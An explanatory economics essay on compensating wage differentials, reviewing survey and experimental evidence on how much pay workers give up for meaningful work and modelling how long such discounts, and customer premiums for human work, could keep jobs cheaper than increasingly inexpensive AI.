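# Using compensating wage differentials to predict which meaningful cognitive jobs survive automation

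## What is a compensating wage differential, and why might it help predict automation?

A compensating wage differential is the difference in pay that makes workers indifferent between a pleasant job and an unpleasant one, other things equal. Economists have used the idea since the eighteenth century to explain why dirty, dangerous or dull work can pay more than the skill it requires would justify. By the same logic, an employer may be able to fill a job for less than the going rate if people find it meaningful. As AI systems take on more of what teachers, carers, artists and journalists do, some workers' willingness to accept less pay for work they care about, together with some customers' willingness to pay more for a person to do it, might help predict which jobs people will keep doing.

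Suppose four equally skilled writers are choosing between two employers. An insurance company pays $60,000 a year for marketing copy, which all four find dull. A children's hospital wants plain guides for parents whose child is about to have surgery. The hours, job security and commute are the same. Ruth would take the hospital job for $48,000, Imran for $52,000 and Carla for $56,000. Joe doesn't care what he writes about, so he wants the full $60,000. These figures are their reservation wages for the hospital job, the lowest wages at which they would take it.

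The purpose of the hospital work is a job amenity, which is anything workers value about a job other than its pay. Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, counts respectful managers and comfortable chairs as amenities along with inherently meaningful work. A person's willingness to pay for an amenity is the most she would give up for it, in money or wages. A worker's meaning discount is the largest share of pay she would give up to have a meaningful job instead of an otherwise equal one. Ruth's is 20 percent and Joe's is zero.

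The wage the hospital must pay depends on how many writers it needs. It can fill one post at $48,000. To fill two, it must also attract Imran, which raises the wage to $52,000 if it pays everyone the same. To fill four, it must pay as much as the insurer, even though Ruth cares about the work as much as before. The last person an employer must attract to fill its posts is called the marginal worker, and that person's reservation wage sets the market wage.

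### From Smith to Rosen

Williams (2015), in *Equalizing wage differentials*, a set of MIT lecture notes, traces the theory to Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Book I, chapter 10. Smith argued that the advantages and disadvantages of different employments, taken as a whole, must be "either perfectly equal or continually tending to equality". If one occupation were plainly better than the rest, people would move into it until its advantages fell back to the level of the others. He limited the claim to employments in the same neighbourhood, where people are free to choose and change their occupation.

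Smith listed five circumstances that make up for low pay in some jobs and offset high pay in others: the agreeableness of the work, the cost of learning the trade, the steadiness of the work, the trust it involves and the chance of success. Agreeableness, in which he included honour, matters most here. A blacksmith seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a coal miner did in eight, because the smith's work was cleaner, safer and above ground. The public executioner, whose work was the most detestable of all, earned more for the amount of work he did than any common tradesman. Honour had the opposite effect, lowering pay in the honourable professions. Opera singers and dancers of Smith's day earned huge fees partly because the public looked down on performing for money, and he predicted that if this prejudice ever faded, more people would apply and the fees would drop.

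Sherwin Rosen's 1986 handbook chapter, *The Theory of Equalizing Differences*, turned this into a model of who ends up in which job. As Williams explains it, a worker in this model sells her labour and simultaneously buys the attributes of her job, and the wage is the net result. In Rosen's example, some jobs are clean and others are smoky, and workers are equally productive but differ in how much they mind the smoke. Each worker therefore has her own Z, the extra pay that would just make up for the smoke. Employers also differ in B, the output per worker they would lose by cleaning up.

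Write Δw for the extra wage that smoky jobs pay. A worker takes a smoky job if Δw is larger than her Z, and an employer leaves the smoke in if its B is larger than Δw. Let G(Δw) be the share of workers whose Z lies below the extra wage, and F(Δw) the share of employers whose B lies below it, with all employers the same size. The market settles at the value Δw* for which

G(Δw*) = 1 − F(Δw*)

or, in words, where the share of workers willing to put up with smoke equals the share of jobs that employers leave smoky. Put dullness in the place of smoke and this is the market for the four writers. The people who mind dullness most end up with the employers for whom meaning comes cheap. A hospital gets its purpose more or less free with the service it provides, while an insurer would have to spend money, or change what it sells, to offer the same. This sorting is the heart of the theory, which Rosen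 (1996), in *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, described as "optimal assignments of workers to jobs".

The assumption that tastes differ seems justified. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) find that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would prefer to work for, and that the non-pay features of jobs account for half of the variation in a given worker's wages.

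One consequence of the model for automation concerns rent, the difference between a person's wage and her reservation wage. If the hospital employs three writers at $56,000, Ruth earns a rent of $8,000 and Carla earns none. The low wage in a meaningful job already reflects the discount that the marginal worker accepts, so further cuts can only come out of the other workers' rent. We therefore can't assume that everyone in a badly paid, much-loved occupation would accept another 20 percent cut.

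Pay can also fall as a field shrinks. If the hospital goes from three writers to one and keeps the one who wants the job most, the wage can drop from $56,000 to $48,000 even if nobody's preferences change. The example assumes the insurer still offers $60,000, which is optimistic. If the insurer automates its copywriting, the writers lose that alternative, and the lowest pay they would accept from the hospital probably falls too.

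### What a pay gap can hide

Low pay in a meaningful job does not prove that workers are accepting less money in exchange for meaning. Smith offered two other explanations. He thought writers and teachers were poor because charities and public funds had trained far too many of them, mostly for church careers they never took up. He also thought young people overrate their chances and so crowd into professions like law, where most entrants fail. Either could also help explain low incomes among musicians and novelists.

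Barriers to entering an occupation can also create pay gaps. Williams recounts how Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets compared American physicians with dentists, whose training and abilities they judged similar. Physicians earned about 32 percent more. Friedman and Kuznets attributed most of the difference between this gap and the one they would have expected to the American Medical Association, which they believed was deliberately limiting the number of doctors.

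Differences in ability have caused the most trouble in practice. People who can command high pay tend to take part of it in the form of better conditions. Rosen called this "the fundamental reason why low paying jobs tend to be the 'worst' jobs", as quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist. A simple comparison across the workforce can therefore show pleasant jobs paying more, even if every worker in them has given up some pay for better conditions. Mas reports that in the United States in 2014, benefits made up over twice as large a share of compensation at the 80th percentile of wages as at the 20th. When Charles Brown reviewed the early wage studies in 1980, he found some clear support for the theory but also "an uncomfortable number of exceptions", which researchers usually explained by the studies' failure to account for ability.

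Amenities also come in bundles. *Work Hours and Amenity Trade-offs*, by Garro-Marín, Thakral and Tô, models a wage as the worker's productivity minus the price of each amenity she gets, with a further adjustment if she gets two together. The paper studies short and flexible hours, but the same logic applies to meaningful work. If a meaningful job with short hours is expensive to provide, a parent who cares a great deal about meaning may still settle for short hours alone, and she will seem indifferent to meaning.

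Mas also raises a more basic doubt. The theory assumes a competitive market in which no worker can do better by changing firms, and he thinks real labour markets don't meet this condition. Where searching for a job is difficult, or where employers have power over wages, some jobs are better than others in every respect. He prefers methods that directly study people's choices between job offers. These objections don't refute the theory. *What is Meaningful Work?* (De Schouwer, Deneus and Forti, 2025) finds a discount of a few percent of pay after correcting for ability, though published wage tables are a poor source for estimating it.

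### Two senses of meaningful work

Researchers do not agree on what "meaning" means. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, Susskind (2023) found that writers use the word for social purpose, the exercise of one's capabilities, and enjoyment, and asked them to be far more explicit about which they intend.

Cassar and Meier (2018), in *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*, distinguish two main sources of meaning in work. One is the organisation's mission, which in most of their examples is some benefit to other people. The other is satisfaction in the activity itself, which comes from autonomy (control over how one does the job), competence (using and stretching one's skills) and relatedness (good ties with colleagues). A hospice nurse with a rigid rota may do a lot for others but get little satisfaction from the activity. Cassar and Meier point to freelance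 journalists, who typically accept lower pay than staff reporters in exchange for more autonomy in how they write their articles.

They put the idea into a formula for a worker's well-being, U:

U = Y(w, e) + M(θ, x, e) − C(e)

Here Y is the benefit of income, which depends on pay w and effort e, and C is the cost of effort. M is meaning, which depends on x, the amounts of mission, autonomy, competence and relatedness in the job, and on θ, the weight this particular worker gives to each. Joe's weights are all zero. M also depends on effort, so a person gets meaning only by doing the work. Cassar and Meier also allow M to depend on the wage, since people may read their pay as recognition. This limits the wage discount, because a pay cut that feels like an insult reduces the meaning that was supposed to make up for it.

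De Schouwer and colleagues tested this framework on more than 1,600 American workers, surveyed repeatedly between 2015 and 2018. They estimate that a 1 percent rise in a worker's sense of social impact is associated with about 0.44 percent more meaning. The figure is 0.31 for autonomy and 0.16 for relatedness. The estimate for competence is close to zero, but too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Workers in health support and social services report high social impact but comparatively little of the rest, while those in computing, business and law tend to report the reverse, so a care assistant and a programmer can both call their work meaningful for different reasons.

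### From wages to a forecast

The forecasting idea is that a person who needs less pay to do a job is harder for a machine to undercut, and that a machine is a poorer substitute when the customer wants a person, even if its work is just as good. The human premium is the extra amount a customer will pay because a person did the work, with quality held equal. If parents pay more for a tutor because she teaches better than the software, that extra pay is not part of the premium. The premium can be negative if customers would rather not deal with a person.

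The discount and the premium need not go together. Many people would write poetry for very little pay, but that doesn't create readers. A hotel guest may insist on a human receptionist who finds the job boring. Both the discount and the premium are also limited. People have rent to pay, so their reservation wages have a floor, and how much protection a discount gives depends on what the machine costs.

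A job can "survive" automation in three senses: people still do the work, someone still pays them for it, and the pay is still enough to live on. A forecast that doesn't distinguish them is of little use. Smith's example was hunting and fishing, which had once been mankind's most important employments but were mostly amusements by his time. Some people still fished as a trade, but people's liking for these employments made "more people follow them than can live comfortably by them". Fishing had survived in the first two senses but was failing in the third. Wherever there is a meaning discount, the preference that keeps people in a job also holds down its pay.

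Cognitive work is the test case because economists long treated its non-routine tasks as safe from machines. Susskind already considered the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks out of date in 2023. He listed medical diagnosis, musical composition and news writing among the tasks that machines were taking on, and the AI systems of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones he considered. Survey research cited by Cassar and Meier finds that the jobs people rate as most meaningful include nursing, therapy, teaching and social work. If these jobs last, it will increasingly be because of what workers will accept and what customers want, rather than because machines cannot do the thinking involved.

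## How much pay do people give up for meaningful work?

Ruth, who would take a 20 percent pay cut to write for the children's hospital, is invented, and most real people would give up far less. In surveys of representative samples of workers, the average meaning discount is usually between 2 and 7 percent of pay. In one large survey, more than half of workers would give up nothing, and about a fifth wanted extra money for a job that did more good. Actual wages are hard to use as a check on these hypothetical answers, because meaningful jobs often pay more than other jobs for reasons that have little to do with what workers would give up.

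### Asking people for their lowest wage

In *Work Meaning and Fair Wages*, De Schouwer, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023) asked workers in the Netherlands and Germany directly how much pay they would give up for meaningful work. They defined meaning only as a job's benefit to other people or to society, leaving out autonomy and skill. Each worker first estimated the monthly take-home wage they could realistically get in a 38-hour-a-week job, then gave the lowest wage at which they would take it. They then imagined that the same job also helped needy people, children or the environment, and said whether they would do it for less. Those who said no could ask for the same wage or more.

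Dutch respondents were willing to give up an average of 5.5 percent of their reservation wage (€146 a month) for meaningful work, and German respondents 2.3 percent (€77). Only 44 percent of the Dutch and 39 percent of the Germans would take any cut. Another 22 percent of the Dutch and 21 percent of the Germans wanted more money, and the rest didn't change their answer. These percentages come from the 2023 version of the paper. The published article, *Work meaning and fair wages* (2025), again finds that only a minority would take a cut, and that people would give up much less pay for meaning than for flexibility.

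The researchers asked other Germans the same questions about different changes to the job. People gave up 9.8 percent of their pay for their favourite of three conveniences: 20 minutes less commuting a day, another day a week at home, or an extra unpaid day off each month. They asked for 5.6 percent more pay when the extra benefit went to the employer's profits instead of to people in need.

How much pay people give up depends only loosely on how much good the job does. De Schouwer and colleagues told some participants what the job's benefit to others was worth. Dutch participants gave up 6.2 percent of pay when the benefit was €100 a month, 2.4 percent when it was €1,000 and 8.9 percent when it was €100,000. Among Germans who were given a figure, the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants who weren't given a figure gave up similar amounts in both countries, 4.5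 percent in Germany and 5.4 percent in the Netherlands. The researchers had worried that naming a sum would make people think about money. If it did, the German average of 2.3 percent is probably too low, and the two countries are more alike than their averages suggest.

### Why some people ask for more

Economists usually treat meaning as an amenity, like a short commute, that nobody should need extra pay to accept. De Schouwer and colleagues argue that meaning is different, because a worker whose job does more good for others may feel she has a stronger claim to good pay. They point to the Covid-19 pandemic, when people noticed how much they depended on nurses, lorry drivers and cashiers. People generally reacted by demanding higher wages for these workers.

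Their model adds fairness to Cassar and Meier's formula for a worker's well-being:

U = w + θm − α(f − w)² − c

Here w is the wage, m is the meaning of the job and c is the cost of effort. The new term contains f, the wage the worker would consider fair, which rises with the good the job does. She gives weight θ to meaning and weight α to fairness. Because the formula squares the gap between the fair wage and the actual one, a large shortfall bothers her far more than a small one.

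Suppose the job starts to do slightly more good, and call the amount of good x. Her reservation wage, w*, then changes at the rate

dw*/dx = −(θm′ − 2α(f − w*)f′) / (1 + 2α(f − w*))

where m′ and f′ are the rates at which meaning and the fair wage rise with x. As long as the fair wage is no lower than w*, the bottom of the fraction is positive, so the direction of the change depends on the top. The reservation wage falls if the extra meaning, θm′, outweighs the extra sense of unfairness, 2α(f − w*)f′. It rises if the unfairness is greater.

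Suppose three writers would each do a dull job for $60,000, which they consider fair, and each value the hospital's purpose at $6,000 a year. All three think a fair wage at the hospital would be $70,000, because the work matters more. With money measured in thousands of dollars, a writer with α = 0 doesn't mind being paid less than the fair wage and will work for $54,000. At α = 0.06, her resentment of the shortfall exactly offsets the value she places on the hospital's purpose, so she wants $60,000. At α = 0.125, she wants $62,000. All three care equally about sick children, though an employer might conclude from the wages they ask for that the third cares least.

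The researchers measured concern for fairness with an imaginary ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of €20 and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. They classed people who turned down more of the low offers as more concerned with fairness. In the Netherlands, this group would give up 2.7 percent of pay for meaningful work, compared with 9.6 percent for everyone else. In Germany, the group wanted 1.2 percent more pay for meaningful work, while everyone else would give up 6.1 percent. Altruism had the opposite effect. More altruistic Germans would give up 9.7 percent, while less altruistic Germans wanted 4.7 percent more.

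Fairness probably doesn't explain every request for a raise. About 20 percent of Germans also wanted more money for a more flexible job, and unfairness seems an unlikely reason for that. De Schouwer and colleagues suggest that people may associate flexible jobs with higher pay, or expect extra costs from working at home. Some may also have found the question confusing. The differences between the fairness groups therefore support the model better than the fact that a fifth of people asked for more.

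### Choosing between two jobs

People find it difficult to name a reservation wage, and some give implausible answers, so many researchers instead ask them to choose between two jobs. For *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (2018), Maestas, Mullen and colleagues gave 1,815 American workers ten such choices each. Most of the jobs resembled the worker's own, except that the wage and two other features varied at random. One of these features was whether the job offered frequent or only occasional opportunities to make a positive impact on the community or society.

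If many people pick the job with frequent opportunities even when it pays less, researchers can work out what those opportunities are worth. Let β be the amount a feature adds to a job's appeal, and δ the amount that a one-unit rise in the logarithm of the wage adds. A worker is indifferent between the two jobs when the one with the feature pays less by the fraction

1 − e^(−β/δ)

Workers valued frequent opportunities to benefit society at 3.9 percent of pay. De Schouwer and colleagues cite the figure from the article's 2023 published version as 3.6 percent. On a $60,000 salary, either figure is a little over $2,000. By the same measure, workers valued setting their own schedule at 9 percent of pay and ten days of paid leave at 16.4 percent.

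The discount is larger if meaning includes the activity itself. The same workers valued independence in how they did their tasks at 3.8 percent of pay, so independence and frequent opportunities to do good would together be worth about 7.5 percent of pay. Maestas and colleagues grouped jobs that never benefit society with those that occasionally do, so they did not measure the value of moving from useless work to useful work.

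This method cannot identify people who would want extra pay to take a meaningful job. Researchers usually leave out pairs of jobs in which one is better in every respect, because they assume everyone would choose it. As De Schouwer and colleagues point out, the estimates of how much pay people would give up for meaningful work can then only be zero or positive.

De Schouwer and Kesternich (2024), in *Work Meaning and the Flexibility Puzzle*, ran a similar experiment with 1,813 Dutch workers. Childless women would give up 9.0 percent of their pay for work that benefits society, mothers 6.7 percent, and men 4.5 to 4.8 percent. The gap between women and men may not hold everywhere, since Maestas and colleagues found no significant difference in the United States.

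Dutch women are also more likely than men to have a highly meaningful job (48 percent against 33 percent). De Schouwer and Kesternich estimate that such jobs offer 19 to 72 percent less flexibility, depending on the sample and on whether flexibility means working from home or adapting one's hours. They attribute this partly to personal contact, which makes work more meaningful but harder to do from home or at odd hours. Someone whose meaningful job pays the going rate may therefore still be giving up flexibility for it.

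### Where the 32 percent figure comes from

Hu and Hirsh (2017), in *Accepting Lower Salaries for Meaningful Work*, found a far larger discount because they asked a different question. They recruited 245 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each participant named one job they could do that would feel personally meaningful and one that would not. The most common meaningful jobs were teacher, writer and artist, while the meaningless ones included accountant, food service worker and banker. On average, participants would accept $32,666 a year for the meaningful job but wanted $52,498 for the other. The average cut was 32 percent.

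The two jobs differ in much more than their benefit to others. Someone who would rather teach than keep accounts may like children, hate spreadsheets or want the holidays. The question also compares the most meaningful job a person can think of with the least meaningful, whereas Maestas and colleagues compared frequent opportunities to do good with occasional ones. Hu and Hirsh describe 32 percent as an upper limit.

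The second study compared people considering the same job. Another 303 participants read a description of the work of a lawyer, a primary school teacher or a delivery driver, and some of them first wrote about how the job might give them a sense of purpose. Their average reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept, was $41,670, 11 percent less than the $46,657 for those who didn't do the exercise. But the effect came from the law job, for which the reservation wage was $51,444 with the exercise and $65,039 without it. The exercise made no significant difference for the other two jobs. People may already see teaching as purposeful, but that probably doesn't explain the result for delivery drivers.

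### Why meaningful jobs often pay more

In raw data, meaningful jobs often pay no less than others, although they should pay less if people give up pay for meaning. Maestas and colleagues found that better-paid Americans have more opportunities to benefit society. In the United States, average pay is $55,486 for the five jobs that Hu and Hirsh's participants most often called meaningful and $44,522 for the five they most often called meaningless.

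One reason is ability bias, which also affected the early wage studies. A gifted writer might work at the children's hospital for $80,000 when the insurance company would pay her $90,000. An ordinary writer earns $60,000 at the insurer. A researcher who compares the two salaries will find that the hospital pays a third more, even though the gifted writer gave up 11 percent of what she could have earned. Adjusting for education and experience helps only a little if employers can recognise talent that researchers can't.

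Maestas and colleagues compared the actual wages of the workers who had made the job choices, adjusting for age, race, education and citizenship. Many features that these workers would give up pay to have came with higher pay. Mas describes the same contradiction for remote work. In experiments, people will take a pay cut to work from home, yet jobs that people can do from home pay more, even after researchers adjust for education, occupation and industry.

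*What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It* (Nikolova and Cnossen, 2020) finds that autonomy, competence and relatedness account for about 60 percent of the variation in how meaningful people find their work. Skilled jobs tend to offer more autonomy and competence and also pay more, which can hide the pay people give up for meaning. *The value of meaningful work*, a Groningen study, finds a trade-off between pay and meaning among jobs with equal opportunities for self-realisation.

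In a 2004 study, Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs, so differences in ability could not explain the differences in pay. As Mas recounts, the more science-oriented jobs, which give researchers more freedom to pursue and publish their own work, offered less money. The pattern disappeared when Stern ignored which offers belonged to which candidate, because the candidates who could command the highest pay were also the most likely to get science-oriented offers. These biologists were giving up pay for autonomy, so the result may not apply to jobs that are meaningful because they benefit others.

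Even if researchers adjusted perfectly for ability, they could not tell from wages what the typical worker would give up, because the market wage depends on the marginal worker. The four writers in the hospital example would give up an average of 10 percent, but a researcher with perfect wage data could find a discount as high as 20 percent or as low as zero, depending on how many of them the hospital hired.

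Mas makes a similar point about safety. If rising health care costs make injuries more expensive and employers respond by making workplaces safer, fewer dangerous jobs remain, and they go to the people who mind danger least. The extra pay for danger should then fall, and someone who looked only at wages might wrongly conclude that workers care less about safety.

### Charities, green industries and job adverts

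Studies that compare whole groups of employers give mixed results, partly because they compare different things. De Schouwer and colleagues review several of them. Laura Leete's 2001 study of US census data found that nonprofit organisations paid no less than businesses, even after she adjusted for industry and occupation. This is a weak test of whether people accept lower pay for meaningful work, because the adjustment removes much of the difference in meaning along with the differences in skill. For example, nurses at charitable and commercial hospitals both look after patients.

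Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2023) compared sectors instead, and found in Swedish administrative data that workers in sectors classed as sustainable earned 9 percent less on average than workers in other sectors. In Switzerland, a 2020 study by Schneider and colleagues found that wages were higher in industries that people considered more immoral, such as tobacco, gambling and weapons. Both results fit the theory, but sectors also differ in profits, job security and the skills they need, so meaning may not explain the whole 9 percent.

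Wilmers and Zhang's *Values and Inequality* (2022) compared American job adverts with the same stated requirements. Adverts that appealed to a social purpose offered lower pay if the job required a degree, but not if it didn't. If graduates are more willing to give up pay for meaning, the discount should be larger in cognitive work than in the economy as a whole. The surveys only partly support this. In De Schouwer and colleagues' experiment, more educated Dutch people gave up 5.5 percentage points more than the less educated. In Germany, the more educated gave up less once the researchers adjusted for pay and other characteristics.

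### Do better-paying employers offer worse jobs?

The problems described so far would arise even if workers could move freely between employers. In practice, people don't hear about every vacancy, and changing jobs is hard. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2024) estimate that for full-time workers in Germany, the cost of switching is equivalent to 40 percent of a year's pay. An employer can therefore offer lower pay and worse conditions than its competitors without losing all its staff, while a more productive firm can afford to offer better pay and better conditions. A researcher comparing these firms would find good pay alongside good conditions, even if every worker would gladly give up some pay for better conditions.

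Sockin (2022), in *Show Me the Amenity*, finds that higher-paying firms in the United States have more satisfied employees and do better on most amenities, though they offer worse job security. The data come mainly from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate and describe their employers. Sockin used topic modelling, a statistical method of finding themes in text, to extract fifty amenities from the descriptions, and followed people who had reviewed more than one employer to separate differences between firms from differences between reviewers.

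Research on Denmark points the other way. Humlum, Rasmussen and Rose (2025), in *Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities*, surveyed 20,000 people who had recently changed jobs and asked for the lowest wage at which they would return to the old one. If a woman who now earns 300,000 kroner would need 330,000 to go back, her new job's amenities are worth 10 percent of her current pay more than her old job's. On average, people who moved to a job with 10 percent higher pay lost 5 percent in the value of their amenities. According to Chicago Booth's *Money Versus Perks*, the loss was 4 percent for women and 7 percent for men.

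The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only 0.7 of the 5 percentage points comes from conditions shared across a firm. The rest comes from the match between the individual worker and the job, such as a commute that is long for one employee and short for another. Sockin's measures cover the firm as a whole, so they leave out most of this match. At the firm level, better-paying employers have slightly better conditions in the American data and slightly worse ones in the Danish data. In both countries, they offer better perks but less security.

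Part of the Danish trade-off may also arise because the study looked at people who changed jobs. Few people would choose a job that pays less and is worse in every other way, so those who accept a pay cut have usually found something they like about the new job. The trade-off may be weaker for workers in general. Neither study isolates how much pay people give up for meaning, although the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, lists social impact among the features associated with high amenity values in the Danish survey.

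### The average and the spread around it

The best evidence on the average pay people give up therefore still comes from experiments that change a job's meaning and nothing else about it. In another such experiment, Kesternich, Schumacher and colleagues (*Money or meaning?*) asked Germans for the lowest wage at which they would do a one-hour job, which was randomly described as having high or low meaning for others. The table compares the main survey results.

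| Study | People | Comparison | Average discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Schouwer and colleagues | German workers | Same job, with or without extra help for others | 2.3% |
| Kesternich and colleagues | Employed Germans | One-hour job with high or low meaning | 3.0%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Maestas and colleagues | US workers | Frequent or occasional opportunities to benefit society | 3.9% |
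| De Schouwer and colleagues | Dutch workers | Same job, with or without extra help for others | 5.5% |
| De Schouwer and Kesternich | Dutch workers | Jobs that benefit society more or less often | 4.5–4.8% for men, 6.7–9.0% for women |
| Hu and Hirsh, second study | US online participants | Same job, with or without reflecting on its purpose | 11% |
| Hu and Hirsh, first study | US online participants | Own choice of a meaningful and a meaningless job | 32% |

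Excluding Hu and Hirsh, whose participants were not a representative sample, a defensible estimate is that people would give up 2 to 7 percent of their pay on average for a moderate increase in a job's benefit to others, with 4 or 5 percent as the best single guess. They would probably give up more to move from pointless work to a vocation, or for a job that also offered autonomy. All the figures depend on what people say they would do, and survey respondents can say they would take less pay without having to take it. However, De Schouwer and colleagues cite studies in which people's stated reservation wages correlate with the job offers they accept.

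Few people are close to the average. In the one-hour job experiment, Kesternich and colleagues found a discount of about 18 percent among the third of people who rated meaning as very important, while unemployed people wanted more money for the meaningful version. People also disagree about which jobs are meaningful. In Hu and Hirsh's study, 44 percent of the jobs that at least one participant listed as meaningful also appeared on another participant's list of meaningless jobs.

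People who would give up the most pay for meaningful work tend to be doing it already. De Schouwer and colleagues found that willingness to pay for meaning was higher in sectors where more employees said they contributed to society. Only 3 percent of their Dutch respondents and 5 percent of the Germans were in the top quarter for willingness to pay and worked in one of the least socially useful sectors. The average for all workers may therefore understate how much pay people in meaningful jobs would give up. A small charity may be able to fill all its jobs with people who would give up a fifth of their pay, but a national school system has to recruit far more widely, and its marginal teacher may not be willing to give up anything.

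## Can accepting lower pay keep a worker cheaper than AI?

A meaning discount of 4 or 5 percent can help a charity hire a writer whom an insurance company also wants, but it gives her little protection against an AI system, whose price may fall by that much within weeks. Under most estimates of how fast AI prices are falling, even the 32 percent discount that Hu and Hirsh found would keep her cheaper than AI for less than an extra year. The discount matters more where customers will pay extra for a person's work and that extra nearly covers her wage.

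### A condition for keeping the job

Take one hour of a person's work, and call the hourly pay she would need in an equal job without special meaning u. The other amounts are:

- m, the money value she puts on the meaning, so that her discount d is m/u
- c, the cost of having AI do the same work
- p, the human premium
- g, the money value of any lead the AI has in quality, which is negative if its work is worse

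Suppose a customer who didn't care who did the work would pay v for what the person produces in that hour. Her work then sells for v + p and the AI's for v + g. An employer that pays her a wage w is left with v + p − w, while one that uses AI is left with v + g − c. The employer therefore prefers her as long as w is no more than c + p − g. She will take the job as long as w is at least u − m. A wage that suits them both exists only if

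u − m ≤ c + p − g

This is a simple synthesis of standard theory, not an established forecasting model. The left side is the worker's reservation wage. The right side corresponds to the cut-off in newer models of automation. Susskind explains that this cut-off separates the tasks machines can take over from the rest, and that it moves as technology improves.

The cost c covers the amount of work a person does in an hour, not an hour of running an AI system. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) are typically several times faster than people. An agent might do an hour of human work in ten minutes.

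Suppose a writer would want $40 an hour for an equivalent job that meant nothing to her, and an AI system can do an hour of her work equally well for $1. If she accepts 5 percent less because the work is meaningful, she will work for $38, and customers must pay at least $37 more for her work than for the AI's. If she accepts 32 percent less, she will work for $27.20, and the premium she needs falls to $26.20. If customers will pay no premium, she can keep the job only by accepting $1 an hour, a discount of 97.5 percent. If the AI's work is worth $5 more to the customer than hers, she needs another $5 of premium at any wage.

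Checking the AI's work also costs money. If an editor who earns $40 an hour spends three minutes on each hour's worth of AI writing, c rises by $2, which protects the writer as much as a 5 percent discount.

### How much time a discount buys

Suppose that customers pay no premium, that AI does the job as well as the writer, and that it starts out costing exactly u. Its cost then falls by a factor k every year, so after t years it is u/kᵗ. A writer with discount d will work for (1 − d)u, and AI becomes cheaper than her when the two are equal:

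u/kᵗ = (1 − d)u

which gives

t = ln(1/(1 − d)) / ln(k)

A writer with no discount would lose her job at the start, so t is how long the discount delays the loss. If AI gets ten times cheaper every year, a 5 percent discount delays it by about 8 days and a 32 percent discount by about 61 days. If the price of AI only halves every year, the delays are about 27 days and 6.7 months.

The formula doesn't include the wage, so the delay is the same for a carer on $15 an hour and a lawyer on $200. To stay cheaper than AI for a year, a worker would have to give up 90 percent of her pay at k = 10, or half of it at k = 2. Doing so for ten years at k = 2 would take a 99.9 percent cut.

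Even these delays may be overestimates, because AI rarely starts out costing as much as a worker. On software tasks that agents can complete, running the agent often costs a small fraction of what a person would charge. People keep their jobs while AI does the work badly, and AI is already cheap by the time it does the work well, so the delay depends on how fast its quality improves. Say AI costs $1 an hour, its mistakes make its work worth $45 less than the writer's, and that gap shrinks by $20 a year. Without a discount, she loses the job when the gap falls to $39. A 5 percent discount lets her keep it until the gap falls to $37, about five weeks later, and a 32 percent discount delays the loss by nearly eight months.

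If customers pay a premium for human work, accepting lower pay can protect a job permanently. Once AI costs almost nothing, a worker stays employed if the premium is at least (1 − d)u. If customers will pay $30 an hour extra for a human writer, a writer who would accept $27.20 keeps her job however cheap AI gets, while one who wants $38 eventually loses hers. At a premium of $20 both lose their jobs, and at $40 neither needs to accept a discount to stay employed. For most jobs, how often customers pay premiums of that size matters more than the discount.

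### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Published estimates of k range from less than 2 to about 1,000, depending on the method, the period and the level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an average of 13, based on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard AI tests in mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam at an average cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

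Prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given level. Roodman and Bye put the initial rate of decline at 75-fold a year and the rate two years later at 4.7-fold. A pay cut would therefore keep workers cheaper than AI for the least extra time when AI has only just become able to do their jobs. At k = 75, a 5 percent cut would add four days.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens (the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for) that each model used to complete a benchmark, so their figures account for the longer reasoning of newer models. They found that the price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, but only about half as fast when they included models that weren't the best value for money. On the science exam, the decline ranged from 31-fold a year for the highest scores to 1.7-fold for the lowest. Cottier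 and colleagues (2025) had estimated a decline of 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to having accounted for longer reasoning and partly to the Cottier study's earlier period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

Price indices, which cover the whole market, show slower declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted list prices for capability, much as statistical agencies adjust computer prices for speed. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, which makes k about 1.7. The 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 10 to 59 percent, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu also could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen, but that test was weak because all its token counts came from the summer of 2026.

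With a similar method, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the annual fall at 71 percent, a k of about 3.4. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year. Most of the improvement came from new models that offered more for the money, while the prices of existing ones did not change. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, with no clear trend for the most powerful. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows chip performance per dollar growing by 49 percent a year, so better chips alone would give a k of about 1.5.

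| Estimate | k | Delay from a 5% discount | Delay from a 32% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13 | 7 days | 55 days |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10 | 8–12 days | 61–87 days |
| Roodman and Bye, after two years | 4.7 | 12 days | 3.0 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4 | 15 days | 3.7 months |
| Du, cheapest models | 1.9 | 30 days | 7.3 months |
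| Zhu | 1.7 | 37 days | 9.1 months |
| Epoch AI, chips alone | 1.5 | 47 days | 11.6 months |

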